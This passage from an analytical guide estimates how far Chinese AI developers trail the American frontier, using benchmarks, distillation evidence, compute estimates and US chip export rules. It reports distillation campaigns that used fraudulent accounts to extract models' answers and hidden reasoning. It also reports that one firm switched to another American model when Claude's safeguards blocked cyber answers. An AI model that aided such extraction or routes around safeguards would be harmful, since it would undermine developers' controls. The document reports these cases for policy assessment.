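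Håvard Tveit Ihle, a researcher at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment who has made his own estimate of the gap, is reluctant to combine CAISI's results with other evaluators' because CAISI didn't run ARC-AGI-2 under the same conditions. CAISI acknowledges that it averages ARC-AGI-2 scores differently from the test's owners, and that its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other people's, probably because of differences in instructions, supporting software and limits on how much text a model may use. These differences are a good reason not to mix CAISI's scores with anyone else's. They matter less for the lag CAISI measured, because it gave the American and Chinese models the same limits and supporting software.

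CAISI also appears to have tried to be fair. It used the settings DeepSeek recommends and reproduced DeepSeek's published result on one test to check that it was running the model properly. For GLM-5.2, it used Z.ai's instructions on the mathematics tests, without which the scores would have been 5 to 10% lower. It reported that V4 Pro was cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven tests.

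CAISI has a conflict of interest, but that is a weak reason to reject its estimate that V4 Pro is eight months behind. The best evidence for the estimate is that people outside the American government get similar answers. Ihle's analysis, *how far behind are open models*, uses 17 benchmarks, eight of them private. It puts open-weight models eight to ten months behind on the private benchmarks and four to six months behind on the public ones. CAISI's estimate is at the low end of Ihle's range for private benchmarks, but CAISI mostly uses public tests, so the two results agree less closely than this suggests.

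### Cyber tests and long tasks

Several of the most careful comparisons cover only computer security. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that these models trail by four to seven months, based on two kinds of test. One is a set of 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it, and V4 Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, released five months before it. CAISI, using different tests, also found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 in computer security.

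The other kind is a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and wasn't at the cyber frontier even when it was new, so V4 Pro trails the frontier by more than seven months on this test. UK AISI gives the simulated attacks less weight because it has only a few of them, but they are closer to the sustained work that matters for superintelligence.

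UK AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the gap narrowed. It warns that this doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. It also thinks its set-up slightly understates what the open-weight models can do.

The two governments' institutes then tested Moonshot's model together, in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). These results are scores with no lag attached:

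| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, overall score | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| ExploitBench, tasks where the model gained full control of the target program | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Simulated network attack, average step reached (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models did so in six and seven. Kimi K3 came out a month after GLM-5.2 and was clearly better, so Chinese models were improving quickly, but it was still far behind the best American ones. The institutes ran only some of their tests because of how Moonshot was hosting the model, and their estimate of its overall cyber ability is based on ExploitBench alone.

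Barry's figure of six to seven months means that GLM-5.3's score on a cyber version of ECI matched the score the closed frontier had reached six to seven months earlier. It can't be the gap between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, as Tom's Hardware reports, because a backward-looking lag compares a model with an older model that performed equally well.

Another way to compare models is by their time horizon, which the research organisation METR defines as the time a human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Lyptus Research applied METR's method to 291 cyber tasks and found open-weight models about 5.7 months behind closed ones, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus also found that time horizons had been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024, so the lag implies that open-weight models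 could do cyber tasks about half as long as closed models could.

The study also shows that results depend heavily on the token limit. GPT-5.3 Codex had a time horizon of 3.1 hours with a limit of two million tokens and 10.5 hours with a limit of ten million. At the study's rate of progress, that difference equals about ten months of progress, which is more than the measured lag. A comparison that gives one model a higher limit than another is therefore nearly useless, and there is reason to distrust an evaluator who doesn't state the limits.

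### Developers' own scores

A developer can mislead with accurate numbers, because it chooses which test results to publish. Moonshot published 35 benchmark results for Kimi K3. By scaling01's count, Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the 35 benchmarks tested vision or the use of software tools, and none of the 35 was a serious mathematics test. When Epoch AI ran early tests on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. Moonshot's published results are evidence of Kimi K3's ability at coding and everyday office work, but they are weak evidence of its general ability.

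CAISI (2025) had already found similar unevenness in November 2025, when it tested Kimi K2 Thinking. The model scored 93% on one set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 92% for GPT-5. On SWE-Bench Verified it scored 56%, compared with 67% for Claude Opus 4, which was more than five months older. So the model was about level with the frontier on the mathematics problems but more than five months behind in software engineering. The 6.7-month lag in the first table averages over differences like these.

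It is less clear why Chinese models do better on public tests. According to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*, Ihle says that Chinese developers seem to "teach to the test", perhaps without meaning to. Benchmark questions and answers spread across the internet and end up in training data. Developers also train their models on tasks that resemble the tests customers look at. Distillation could have a similar effect, since a model that imitates another's answers may learn the common kinds of question better than the rare ones. American developers have the same temptations, so public tests probably overstate every model's ability to some degree, but they seem to overstate that of Chinese models more, which would make the lag look smaller than it is.

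### Why percentages and leaderboards disagree

Bloomberg Intelligence's 3% figure is a ratio of two LiveBench scores, so it doesn't measure a lag in time. To calculate the lag, an assessor would need to know when an American model first reached DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score of 81.1.

Even as a measure of ability, the percentage gap depends on whether it compares points scored or points lost. DeepSeek's model scored 3% lower than Anthropic's, but it lost 14% more points (18.9 out of 100, compared with 16.6). The Business Times also reports that V4.1 Flash ranked sixth and that only three of LiveBench's top 15 models were Chinese, which makes the gap seem larger than 3% does.

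Another problem with the Artificial Analysis index is that it changed during the year. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports August scores of 63 for Claude Opus 5, 60 for both GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, and 53 for GLM-5.2. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs GLM-5.2*, which uses version 4.3 of the index, gives scores of 51 for Opus 5 and 39 for GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2's gap to Opus 5 thus grew from 16% to 24%, although neither model had changed.

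The October rebuild around held-out questions pushed the Chinese models down further. By late November the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 points to Claude Fable 5.2's 65, a gap of 28%. Bloomberg Intelligence had published its figure of 3% less than two months earlier. Part of the change is real, because Anthropic had released a better model in the meantime. But a plot of the index's scores over the year that doesn't account for changes of version would falsely show Chinese models collapsing in the autumn.

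The index's mix of tasks is another reason, besides private questions, that it disagrees with ECI. In July, scaling01 calculated that Kimi K3 trailed the frontier by 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis index as it then stood, about a quarter of its lag on ECI. Software-tool tasks and short coding problems made up 58% of the index, and Kimi K3 is strong at both. scaling01 regards the index as a measure of everyday usefulness, which seems right. The index can help a business choose a model, but it is a poor guide to who might build superintelligence.

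### A procedure for the assessor

Three measures are enough for most companies, as long as they don't rely on the same tests. The first should be ECI, because it covers the most models. The assessor should use release dates to calculate the lag from a single edition of ECI, then repeat the calculation for the top and bottom of the Chinese model's interval. The second should come from an evaluator that ran the model itself and kept some of the questions private, which is currently usually CAISI. The third should be a measure of performance on long tasks, such as UK AISI's simulated attacks or a time horizon, because a model that answers exam questions well may still fail after a few hours of work.

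If the three estimates disagree, the assessor should keep the whole range and find out why they differ before averaging them. When a public test and a private one give different lags, the private one deserves more weight, because building superintelligence means solving problems without published answers, and private tests come closer to that.

Cloutier and colleagues argue that using one fixed set of benchmarks for every model in history is a mistake. A test can't show which of the best models is ahead when they all score above 95% or all score near zero, so old tests need replacing.

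Figures that should carry almost no weight include a developer's own table of results, a percentage gap on a single leaderboard, and a change over time that spans two versions of an index. A claim that a company is some number of months behind is also of little use unless it specifies the kind of task and the older model the company has matched. Press reports often leave out both.

Many companies won't have three measures. If no independent evaluator has tested a company's models, the company's lag is unknown, but it can't be shorter than that of the best Chinese model on the same measure. This applies to ByteDance, Tencent and Xiaomi wherever the only evidence is a video ranking or developer usage.

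For example, a fair entry for Z.ai, based on GLM-5.2, would be "six months, and probably between four and eight, as of 16 June 2026". GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on the Artificial Analysis index in June. CAISI found an overall lag of six months, and UK AISI's cyber tests showed a lag of four months on short tasks and almost seven on the simulated attack. On most shared tests, GLM-5.2 also did about as well as V4 Pro, which CAISI had put eight months behind.

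## Checking how much of a score comes from other companies' models

The lag from the previous step doesn't show how much of a model's ability its developer produced alone. Suppose two companies are both six months behind, and one relies on its own training methods while the other relies on answers from Claude, Anthropic's family of models. If Anthropic cuts off access, the first company should stay about six months behind, but the second will probably fall further behind. The second would also have no stronger model to learn from if it caught up. ChinaTalk estimates that losing American help would roughly double the lag, but that figure is for China as a whole, so an assessor still has to find out how much each company relies on that help.

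### What distillation passes on

A student model can learn whatever is visible in a stronger model's answers, including their style, the reasoning behind them if the student's developer can get it, and skill at the kinds of task the developer asked about. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, explains that distillation can speed up or replace some stages of training but can't copy a whole model. Toner leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and once sat on OpenAI's board.

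A company with hundreds of billions of tokens of Claude's answers would still have to pretrain a model of its own, because pretraining takes far more text than that. Huawei and Meituan each pretrained a model on at least 30 trillion tokens. Anthropic attributes 151 million exchanges with Claude to Alibaba, more than to any other company. If each exchange averaged 5,000 tokens, which is a guess, the total would be about 750 billion tokens, or 2.5% of 30 trillion. Distilled text matters more than its volume suggests, though, because post-training uses much less text than pretraining and depends more on the text's quality.

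Nathan Lambert, who writes about how developers train models, points out in Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* that a company can't simply distil the practice environments that reinforcement learning needs, the systems that run those environments at scale, or the algorithms for combining them.

### Who accuses whom, and on what evidence

Anthropic has made the most detailed accusations. In February, its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) blamed DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax for 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) named seven Chinese developers and gave counts for five of them. These counts total about 190 million exchanges but cover different periods. The daily averages below divide each count by the number of days in its period, and for Alibaba and Moonshot they assume that the activity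 lasted all three months.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high. The counts don't measure how much each company gained. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected, while Alibaba also had Claude help with its research into model design. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, and collected the answers for training.

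Anthropic says it has high confidence in these attributions, but only Anthropic can see its logs, and it competes with the companies it names. Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) notes that Anthropic has also consistently favoured export restrictions on China. These are reasons to be careful with its claims about how much distillation helps, but weaker reasons to doubt that the exchanges happened, because the figures are specific and a false one would embarrass the company.

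A company that Anthropic doesn't name may still have relied on other companies' models. ByteDance and Tencent are not among the seven it names, but Anthropic found that SenseTime had bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and a company that buys transcripts may never appear in Anthropic's logs.

OpenAI's evidence is thinner. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an attempt to extract the hidden reasoning of the company's models, and links the core of it to people associated with Moonshot. Johnson's (2026) *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* notes that OpenAI gave no hard evidence for that link. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, OpenAI counted 16,000 requests on 24 and 25 July, but didn't say how many had succeeded and couldn't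 establish that a single group was responsible. Moonshot had released Kimi K3 on 16 July, so those requests can't explain Kimi K3's performance.

Some evidence comes from people who don't sell a rival model. The Stack reports that eight researchers from seven institutions published work suggesting that Moonshot may have found a way to obtain American models' hidden reasoning, and that their work also implicated GLM-5.2.

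The American government makes the strongest claim. On 8 September the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models since late 2024. The agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. They also argued that DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the cost of data obtained through distillation. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) puts the amount extracted at billions of tokens. That amount shows that the companies distilled on a large scale, but judging whether distillation is the "core" would require knowing how much worse their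 models would be without it.

The White House has made a narrower claim. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said on 22 July that the government had information that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3, as SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026) reports. In September, Anthropic said Moonshot had collected answers from Claude, but mostly from Opus, which is less capable than Fable, so its account only partly supports Kratsios. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models drew on OpenAI's, even though he had an obvious interest in agreeing with Kratsios, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

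On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Their report adds less evidence than it seems to. On distillation, the committees drew on the three agencies' advisory and on talks with American AI developers, so their conclusion partly repeats the earlier accusations. They also had classified briefings, which outsiders can't assess. They requested documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor, but these are American users of Chinese models and wouldn't know how the models were trained. Both committees want Congress to fund an American alternative to Chinese open-weight models and to punish distillation, and the finding helps their case.

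### Denials and other explanations

Moonshot rejected the accusation in July. It told China's National Business Daily that Kimi K3's gains came from original changes to the model's architecture, according to The Business Times. That may be true, but distillation could also have helped, because a better architecture mostly helps a model get more out of its computing power, while distilled answers mostly help in post-training. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, so anyone can inspect the architecture, but the weights don't include a record of the training data. Moonshot issued its denial two months before Anthropic published its counts, so the denial doesn't cover them.

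China's Commerce Ministry also rejected the accusations and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. It has a point about how common the practice is. Fortune (2026) reports that Thinking Machines, an American company, used Kimi K2.5 to produce early post-training data for its Inkling model. But Moonshot had released Kimi K2.5 for anyone to use, while Anthropic doesn't allow people to use Claude from China or to train competing models with it.

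Lambert's analysis of GLM-5.3 is the best case for thinking that distillation is a minor factor. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same pretrained model as GLM-5.2 and says that the only change was much more post-training, with more environments, more varied tasks and more computing power. The result matched or beat Kimi K3 on many benchmarks with about a third of the parameters. Lambert attributes this mainly to things other than distillation:

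- Z.ai releases a model within days of finishing it. Lambert thinks the American companies' longer delays are probably the largest reason the gap looks small.
- GLM-5.3 is probably a narrower model than its American rivals. It doesn't handle images, and Z.ai has fewer kinds of customer to satisfy.
- American data companies sell training environments to Chinese developers. Some of these may be the same ones that American developers use, though Lambert is unsure how large the trade is.
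- Z.ai's researchers are very good. The company dates from 2019, has close ties to Tsinghua University and probably gets more out of each chip than OpenAI or Anthropic does.

He also thinks Z.ai tunes its models to benchmarks a little more than the American companies do, because its share price responds to the scores. Benchmark tuning means training a model so heavily for the tests that its scores overstate how well it works in practice. Many developers do some of this, for example by buying data for benchmarks where they are behind. Moonshot was fairly open about the gap between scores and practical performance. When it released Kimi K3, it admitted that users would find the model clearly worse to work with than the best from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*.

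Published research also narrows the gap, and it's open to everyone. Google researchers published the original method of distillation in 2015, for example.

Of these explanations, only original methods directly suggest that a company could lead. Benchmark tuning and early release make the lag look smaller than it is. Bought environments are a form of dependence, but they don't require a stronger model to exist, so a company could keep using them after it took the lead.

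Lambert wrote in August, before Anthropic's report, part of which weakens his argument. Anthropic says Z.ai had Claude write training tasks, solve them, set up tests and filter data, and that Alibaba used Claude to help build its reinforcement-learning environments. So although a company can't distil an environment, it can use an American model to help build one. But Toner, who has no model to sell and accepts that the evidence of distillation is strong, told the Senate in April that distillation is unlikely to be the only or even the main reason Chinese companies follow so quickly. Most likely, the named companies distilled on a large scale but still made most of their progress through their own skill, though nobody outside the companies can say what percentage came from each.

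### Tests of independence

The easiest test is to compare a model's scores on public and held-out questions. CAISI and Ihle both found that Chinese models tend to do worse on the held-out ones. A large difference is a warning, but either distillation or benchmark tuning can cause it.

Results on abilities that American companies block are better evidence about distillation in particular. Anthropic's filters stop Claude from answering advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers would see few examples of advanced hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this is why Kimi K3 has strong general scores but only 32% on ExploitBench. The leading American models scored 76%, with their safeguards turned off for the test. Kimi K3 may also have scored low because Moonshot didn't train it much for hacking.

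Anthropic, by contrast, found that distilling a frontier model can improve a student model's cyber abilities even when the collected answers contain little about the subject. But Z.ai's behaviour fits The Decoder's explanation better. Anthropic says that before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai set out to collect cyber answers specifically, gave up on Fable because of its safeguards, and turned to another American company's model. Z.ai would have had little reason to do that if skill in other subjects carried over to cyber well enough.

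Tasks that no leading model has solved are a harder test, because a Chinese company can't have copied the solutions from another company's model. The assessor should use a list of tasks that were unsolved before the model's release and check that no solution was already public. One success could be luck or a narrow specialism, but repeated successes across several subjects would be strong evidence that a company could lead. Scoring above the American models on an ordinary benchmark, as GLM-5.3 did on some, is weaker evidence, because a company can distil a stronger model first and then use reinforcement learning to surpass it on tasks that a computer can check.

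Another sign of original work is other developers adopting a company's methods. Outsiders can use this to check Moonshot's claim about Kimi K3. If the new architecture explains the gains, competitors who can inspect it have a strong reason to copy it in their own pretraining. Cursor building a product on Kimi doesn't count, because a customer may choose a model for its price. Adoption takes months to show up, so this test works better on last year's models than on this year's.

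None of these tests measures the effect of distillation in months, so an assessor shouldn't adjust the measured lag for it. It's better to record beside the lag whether the company's dependence on other companies' models looks low, moderate or high, and why. The unadjusted lag is still the right figure for judging whether the company can follow within a year, as long as its access to those models continues.

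### What happened when access tightened

The most direct test is whether a company slows down when it loses access to the outputs of American models. American developers strengthened their defences against distillation during 2026. OpenAI says that by 28 July it had fully disrupted the campaign it described. Anthropic now gives users summaries of Claude's reasoning, which are less useful for training, and can require users it finds suspicious to verify their identity.

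These defences appear to have had some effect. People familiar with Z.ai and Moonshot told Reuters that the defences had slowed both companies, and that Moonshot had begun distilling models from Google and Meta instead, The Business Times reports. The sources are anonymous, and a company that is behind schedule may prefer to blame outsiders. But their account is awkward for Moonshot, which had played down distillation in public, and it doesn't come from an American competitor. If it is right, Moonshot still depends on other companies' stronger models.

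The delays to GLM-5.5 and Kimi K4 can't show how strong that dependence is, because an American rule restricting Chinese companies' use of overseas chips took effect on 19 November, and losing computing power would also slow a company down. The kind of work that slows down could help distinguish the two causes. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, told VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, that he expects the loss of American outputs to show first in updates to existing models, which depend on post-training, and the loss of chips to show mainly in the large pretraining runs behind new flagship models.

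By that standard the evidence so far is mixed. Z.ai released GLM-5.4, an update to an existing model, on 23 November, so tighter defences hadn't stopped its post-training. But it may have trained GLM-5.4 partly on answers it collected in the summer, in which case any slowdown would come later. GLM-5.5 was already late when the chip rule began, so the rule probably didn't cause the original delay. However, a model of 3 trillion parameters could run late for ordinary technical reasons.

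A better comparison should be possible in 2027, because the companies don't all depend on the same things. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily on overseas data centres, while other developers train on a mixture of Nvidia and Chinese hardware. DeepSeek has been working with Huawei on systems that use its chips, and DeepSeek is also one of the heaviest users of Claude, according to Anthropic's figures. If DeepSeek's updates slow down as much as Moonshot's and Alibaba's, the cause is more likely to be the loss of outputs from American models than the loss of chips. Chips are the likelier cause if only Moonshot and Alibaba slow down.

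## Estimating the computing power a company can use

A company that loses access to other developers' models can still improve its own if it has enough chips. Chinese companies rarely publish how many they have, so an assessor has to estimate the number. The models a company has already trained indicate roughly how many chips it must have had, and the chip supply indicates how many it could get for its next model.

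### From a model to a number of chips

A simple formula gives the approximate training compute of a language model:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The model does about two, a multiplication and an addition, to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. The formula uses active parameters because most large models now use only a small fraction of their parameters for any one token. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but activates 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training compute was about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate is 3.4 × 10²⁴.

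The next step is to convert operations into a number of chips. Nvidia's H100 can do at most about 989 trillion operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other, so 40% of the maximum is a reasonable figure for a well-run cluster. At that rate, an H100 does about 3.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a day.

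DeepSeek published the chip time for DeepSeek-V3, so it can be used to check the calculation. The calculation gives 2.3 million chip-hours, and DeepSeek reported 2.8 million on the H800, a version of the H100 made for China with the same arithmetic speed but slower connections between chips. (The well-known cost of $5.6 million assumes $2 per chip-hour.) An error of that size hardly matters when comparing companies that differ by a factor of ten or more.

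The table applies the same conversion to Epoch AI's estimates. Epoch AI labels the last three speculative.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | H100s needed to train it in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 1,000 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 1,200 |
| Qwen3-Max | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 4,400 |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 19,300 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 146,000 |

GPT-5 took about four times as much training compute as Qwen3-Max, and Grok 4 took 33 times as much. But more compute didn't reliably produce a better model. Qwen3-Max took more than three times as much as Kimi K2 Thinking and got almost the same score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Grok 4 took over seven times as much as GPT-5 and scored lower. A large training run is therefore better evidence of how large a run a company can attempt than of how good the model will be.

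The formula also leaves out some of the computation used to train a model. Moonshot pretrained Kimi K2 with 32 billion active parameters on 15.5 trillion tokens, which gives 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI's figure for Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot built on the same base model, is 40% higher, presumably because it includes post-training. As companies do more post-training, the formula will underestimate the total by more.

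For an unreleased model, the assessor has to guess the missing numbers and calculate a range. Z.ai's delayed GLM-5.5 is meant to have about 3 trillion parameters. Kimi K2 activates about 3% of its parameters and DeepSeek-V3 about 5.5%, so GLM-5.5 might activate 96 to 165 billion. If Z.ai pretrains it on 30 trillion tokens, about as many as Meituan and Huawei used this year, the run would take 1.7 to 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That would require 5,000 to 9,000 H100s for 100 days, not counting post-training. Neither the active share nor the token count comes from Z.ai, but the estimate would have to be at least five times too high for Z.ai to need only the thousand H100s that would have been enough for DeepSeek-V3.

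### Why the final run is a small part of the total

Developers first try new designs and training methods on smaller models, and most of those trials fail. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, including about $2 billion to run models for users. Most of the other $5 billion went to research and experiments, and a minority went to the final training runs of models that OpenAI released.

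A company with exactly enough chips for its final run would have to stop experimenting for the 100 days the run takes. It would also have to choose its design with little testing, and a bad choice could waste the whole run.

A company also needs chips to serve users. Serving takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, a third of what training takes. Total serving arithmetic therefore equals training arithmetic once a model has processed three times as many tokens for users as it was trained on, or about 44 trillion tokens for DeepSeek-V3. Generating the many attempts used in reinforcement learning adds a similar load.

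SemiAnalysis estimated that pretraining would take 7% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing power by late 2026. A company that divided its chips the same way would need about 14 times as many chips as its pretraining run used on average over the year. Most Chinese developers have fewer paying users, so they can manage with a smaller multiple. They can also give away a model's weights and let other companies pay for the chips that run it.

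### Four sources of chips

To add up different kinds of chip, analysts convert them to H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same computing power. Chinese companies have four sources of computing power: Nvidia chips already in China, new legal imports, chips rented abroad and chips made in China.

Nvidia sold its A100 to China until American rules stopped it in 2022, then the A800 and H800, which have slower links between chips, until 2023, and after that the H20. Dividing Nvidia's reported sales to China by the price of each chip gives a rough count, which the assessor should reduce to allow for wear. A count isn't enough, because the chips differ in what they do well. The H20 does arithmetic at only 15% of the H100's speed, so a million H20s are equal to 150,000 H100s for training. But it reads its memory slightly faster than an H100, which matters more when a model is answering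 users. A company with many H20s can use them to serve its customers and keep its better chips for training.

The stock already in China includes smuggled chips, which don't appear in anyone's accounts. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Because that range is so wide, a total that includes smuggled chips can't be precise. Court cases give only a lower limit. 80,000 Hours describes one in which a smuggling network replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, and moved or tried to move at least $160 million worth of chips.

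Trade figures also provide evidence about smuggling. After Malaysia began to require permits for exporting AI chips, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%, according to 80,000 Hours. The drop suggests that many of those servers had contained restricted chips, though the new paperwork may also have deterred some legitimate sellers. An assessor should estimate the number of smuggled chips as a range and avoid counting them twice if a figure for Malaysian data centres already includes them.

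Legal imports of Nvidia's advanced chips need the approval of both the American and Chinese governments. In April 2025 the United States began to require licences for H20 exports to China, then said in July that it would grant them. Chinese regulators then questioned Nvidia about supposed security risks in the chip and discouraged companies from buying it. In January 2026 the United States approved sales of the H200, which matches the H100's arithmetic speed and has more memory, but Beijing told its AI companies to hold off on buying it, in order to protect China's own chip industry.

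The American terms for selling the H200 to China appeared in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January. An independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States, and the buyer must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely. The terms also limit sales to half the quantity of the same product that customers in the United States have received. This limit has had little effect so far because Beijing's own limit is tighter. But Beijing could relax its limit within a week, and Chinese companies could then buy many good chips quickly. A forecast covering several years should allow for this possibility.

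80,000 Hours reports that in 2026 Chinese companies also bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards, which neither government was stopping. These cards are made for games and design work and fall just below the American export limit. That limit is 4,800 on the scale the rules use, and an H100 rates about 15,800, so a million cards have at most the raw power of about 300,000 H100s. Graphics cards have much less memory and slower connections than data-centre chips, so they are far better suited to answering users than to a large training run.

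Renting has been the largest channel through which Chinese companies get American chips, according to 80,000 Hours, and most of the rented chips are in Malaysia and Singapore. An assessor can look for rental contracts or estimate the number of chips from a data centre's electricity supply. An H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server, network and cooling, so a 100-megawatt site can power about 70,000 of them. Neither method shows who uses the chips, since the operator may divide them among many customers.

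A detail in a news story is sometimes enough to estimate a company's computing power. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia, where they had rented about 300 servers, with suitcases full of hard drives because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months. If each server held the standard eight chips, they had about 2,400 chips. If those were H100s, they could have repeated DeepSeek-V3's training in about 40 days.

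### The American rule on rented chips

Until November the United States controlled who could receive advanced chips, but it let Chinese companies rent them abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, had since November 2023 required a licence to export these chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the chips were going. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) repeated this in May. ByteDance therefore needed a licence to put H100s in its own data centre in Malaysia, but it could rent the same chips from a Malaysian company. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had advised that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing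 to the user.

A new rule closed most of this gap on 19 November. BIS's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls* gives its purpose as preventing companies from getting around existing restrictions "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries". BIS calls the hardware "super intelligence (SI) chips", meaning the chips used for today's AI.

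The rule applies to computing power supplied to companies based in China, Macau or any other place under an American arms embargo. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) puts the number of countries in the group at 22. A Chinese company can't avoid the rule by setting up a subsidiary in Singapore, because the rule depends on where the ultimate parent is based. Paying a foreign firm to train a model doesn't avoid it either. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the rule also covers chips used to train or supply models for Chinese companies.

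Whoever supplies or operates the chips needs a licence if they know, or have good reason to believe, that a data centre will give a covered company more than a set amount of computing power. The rule also covers chips that are already installed. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), an operator who starts using them for a Chinese customer above the limit needs a licence at that point.

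BIS sets the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's rating is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100's rating is 989 × 16, or about 15,800, so about 760 H100s would reach the limit. Reuters, in The Business Times, rounds this to 750. Newer chips have higher ratings, and about 330 of Nvidia's B200s would reach the limit.

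At 40% utilisation, 750 H100s do about 2.6 × 10²² operations a day. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough chips to repeat, in about 130 days, the training of DeepSeek-V3, which is as large as the model that alarmed investors in early 2025. Pretraining a model the size of GLM-5.5 on the same chips would take between two and three years. A company can also run experiments on small models, or a modest service for users, while staying below the limit.

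The limit applies to one data centre or to several linked ones that share work. On that wording, a company might rent 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected sites without anyone needing a licence. It could run ten separate experiments or serve users in ten countries, but the chips would count together if it linked the sites for one training run. The rule therefore restricts large training runs more than the total number of chips a company can rent.

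BIS also exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show people in online shops and on social media, as long as the use is reported. ByteDance runs very large ones for TikTok. A data centre could lawfully hold thousands of chips for that purpose. Using some of them to train a language model would break the rule, but it would be hard to detect from outside.

Operators already supplying Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. According to VOA, BIS gave the deadline as 17 February 2027 in guidance of 1 December and said it would decide case by case. Case-by-case review is milder than a presumption of refusal, but nobody outside the government can yet say how many licences it will grant. Moonshot, which trains mainly on rented chips, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all of those chips.

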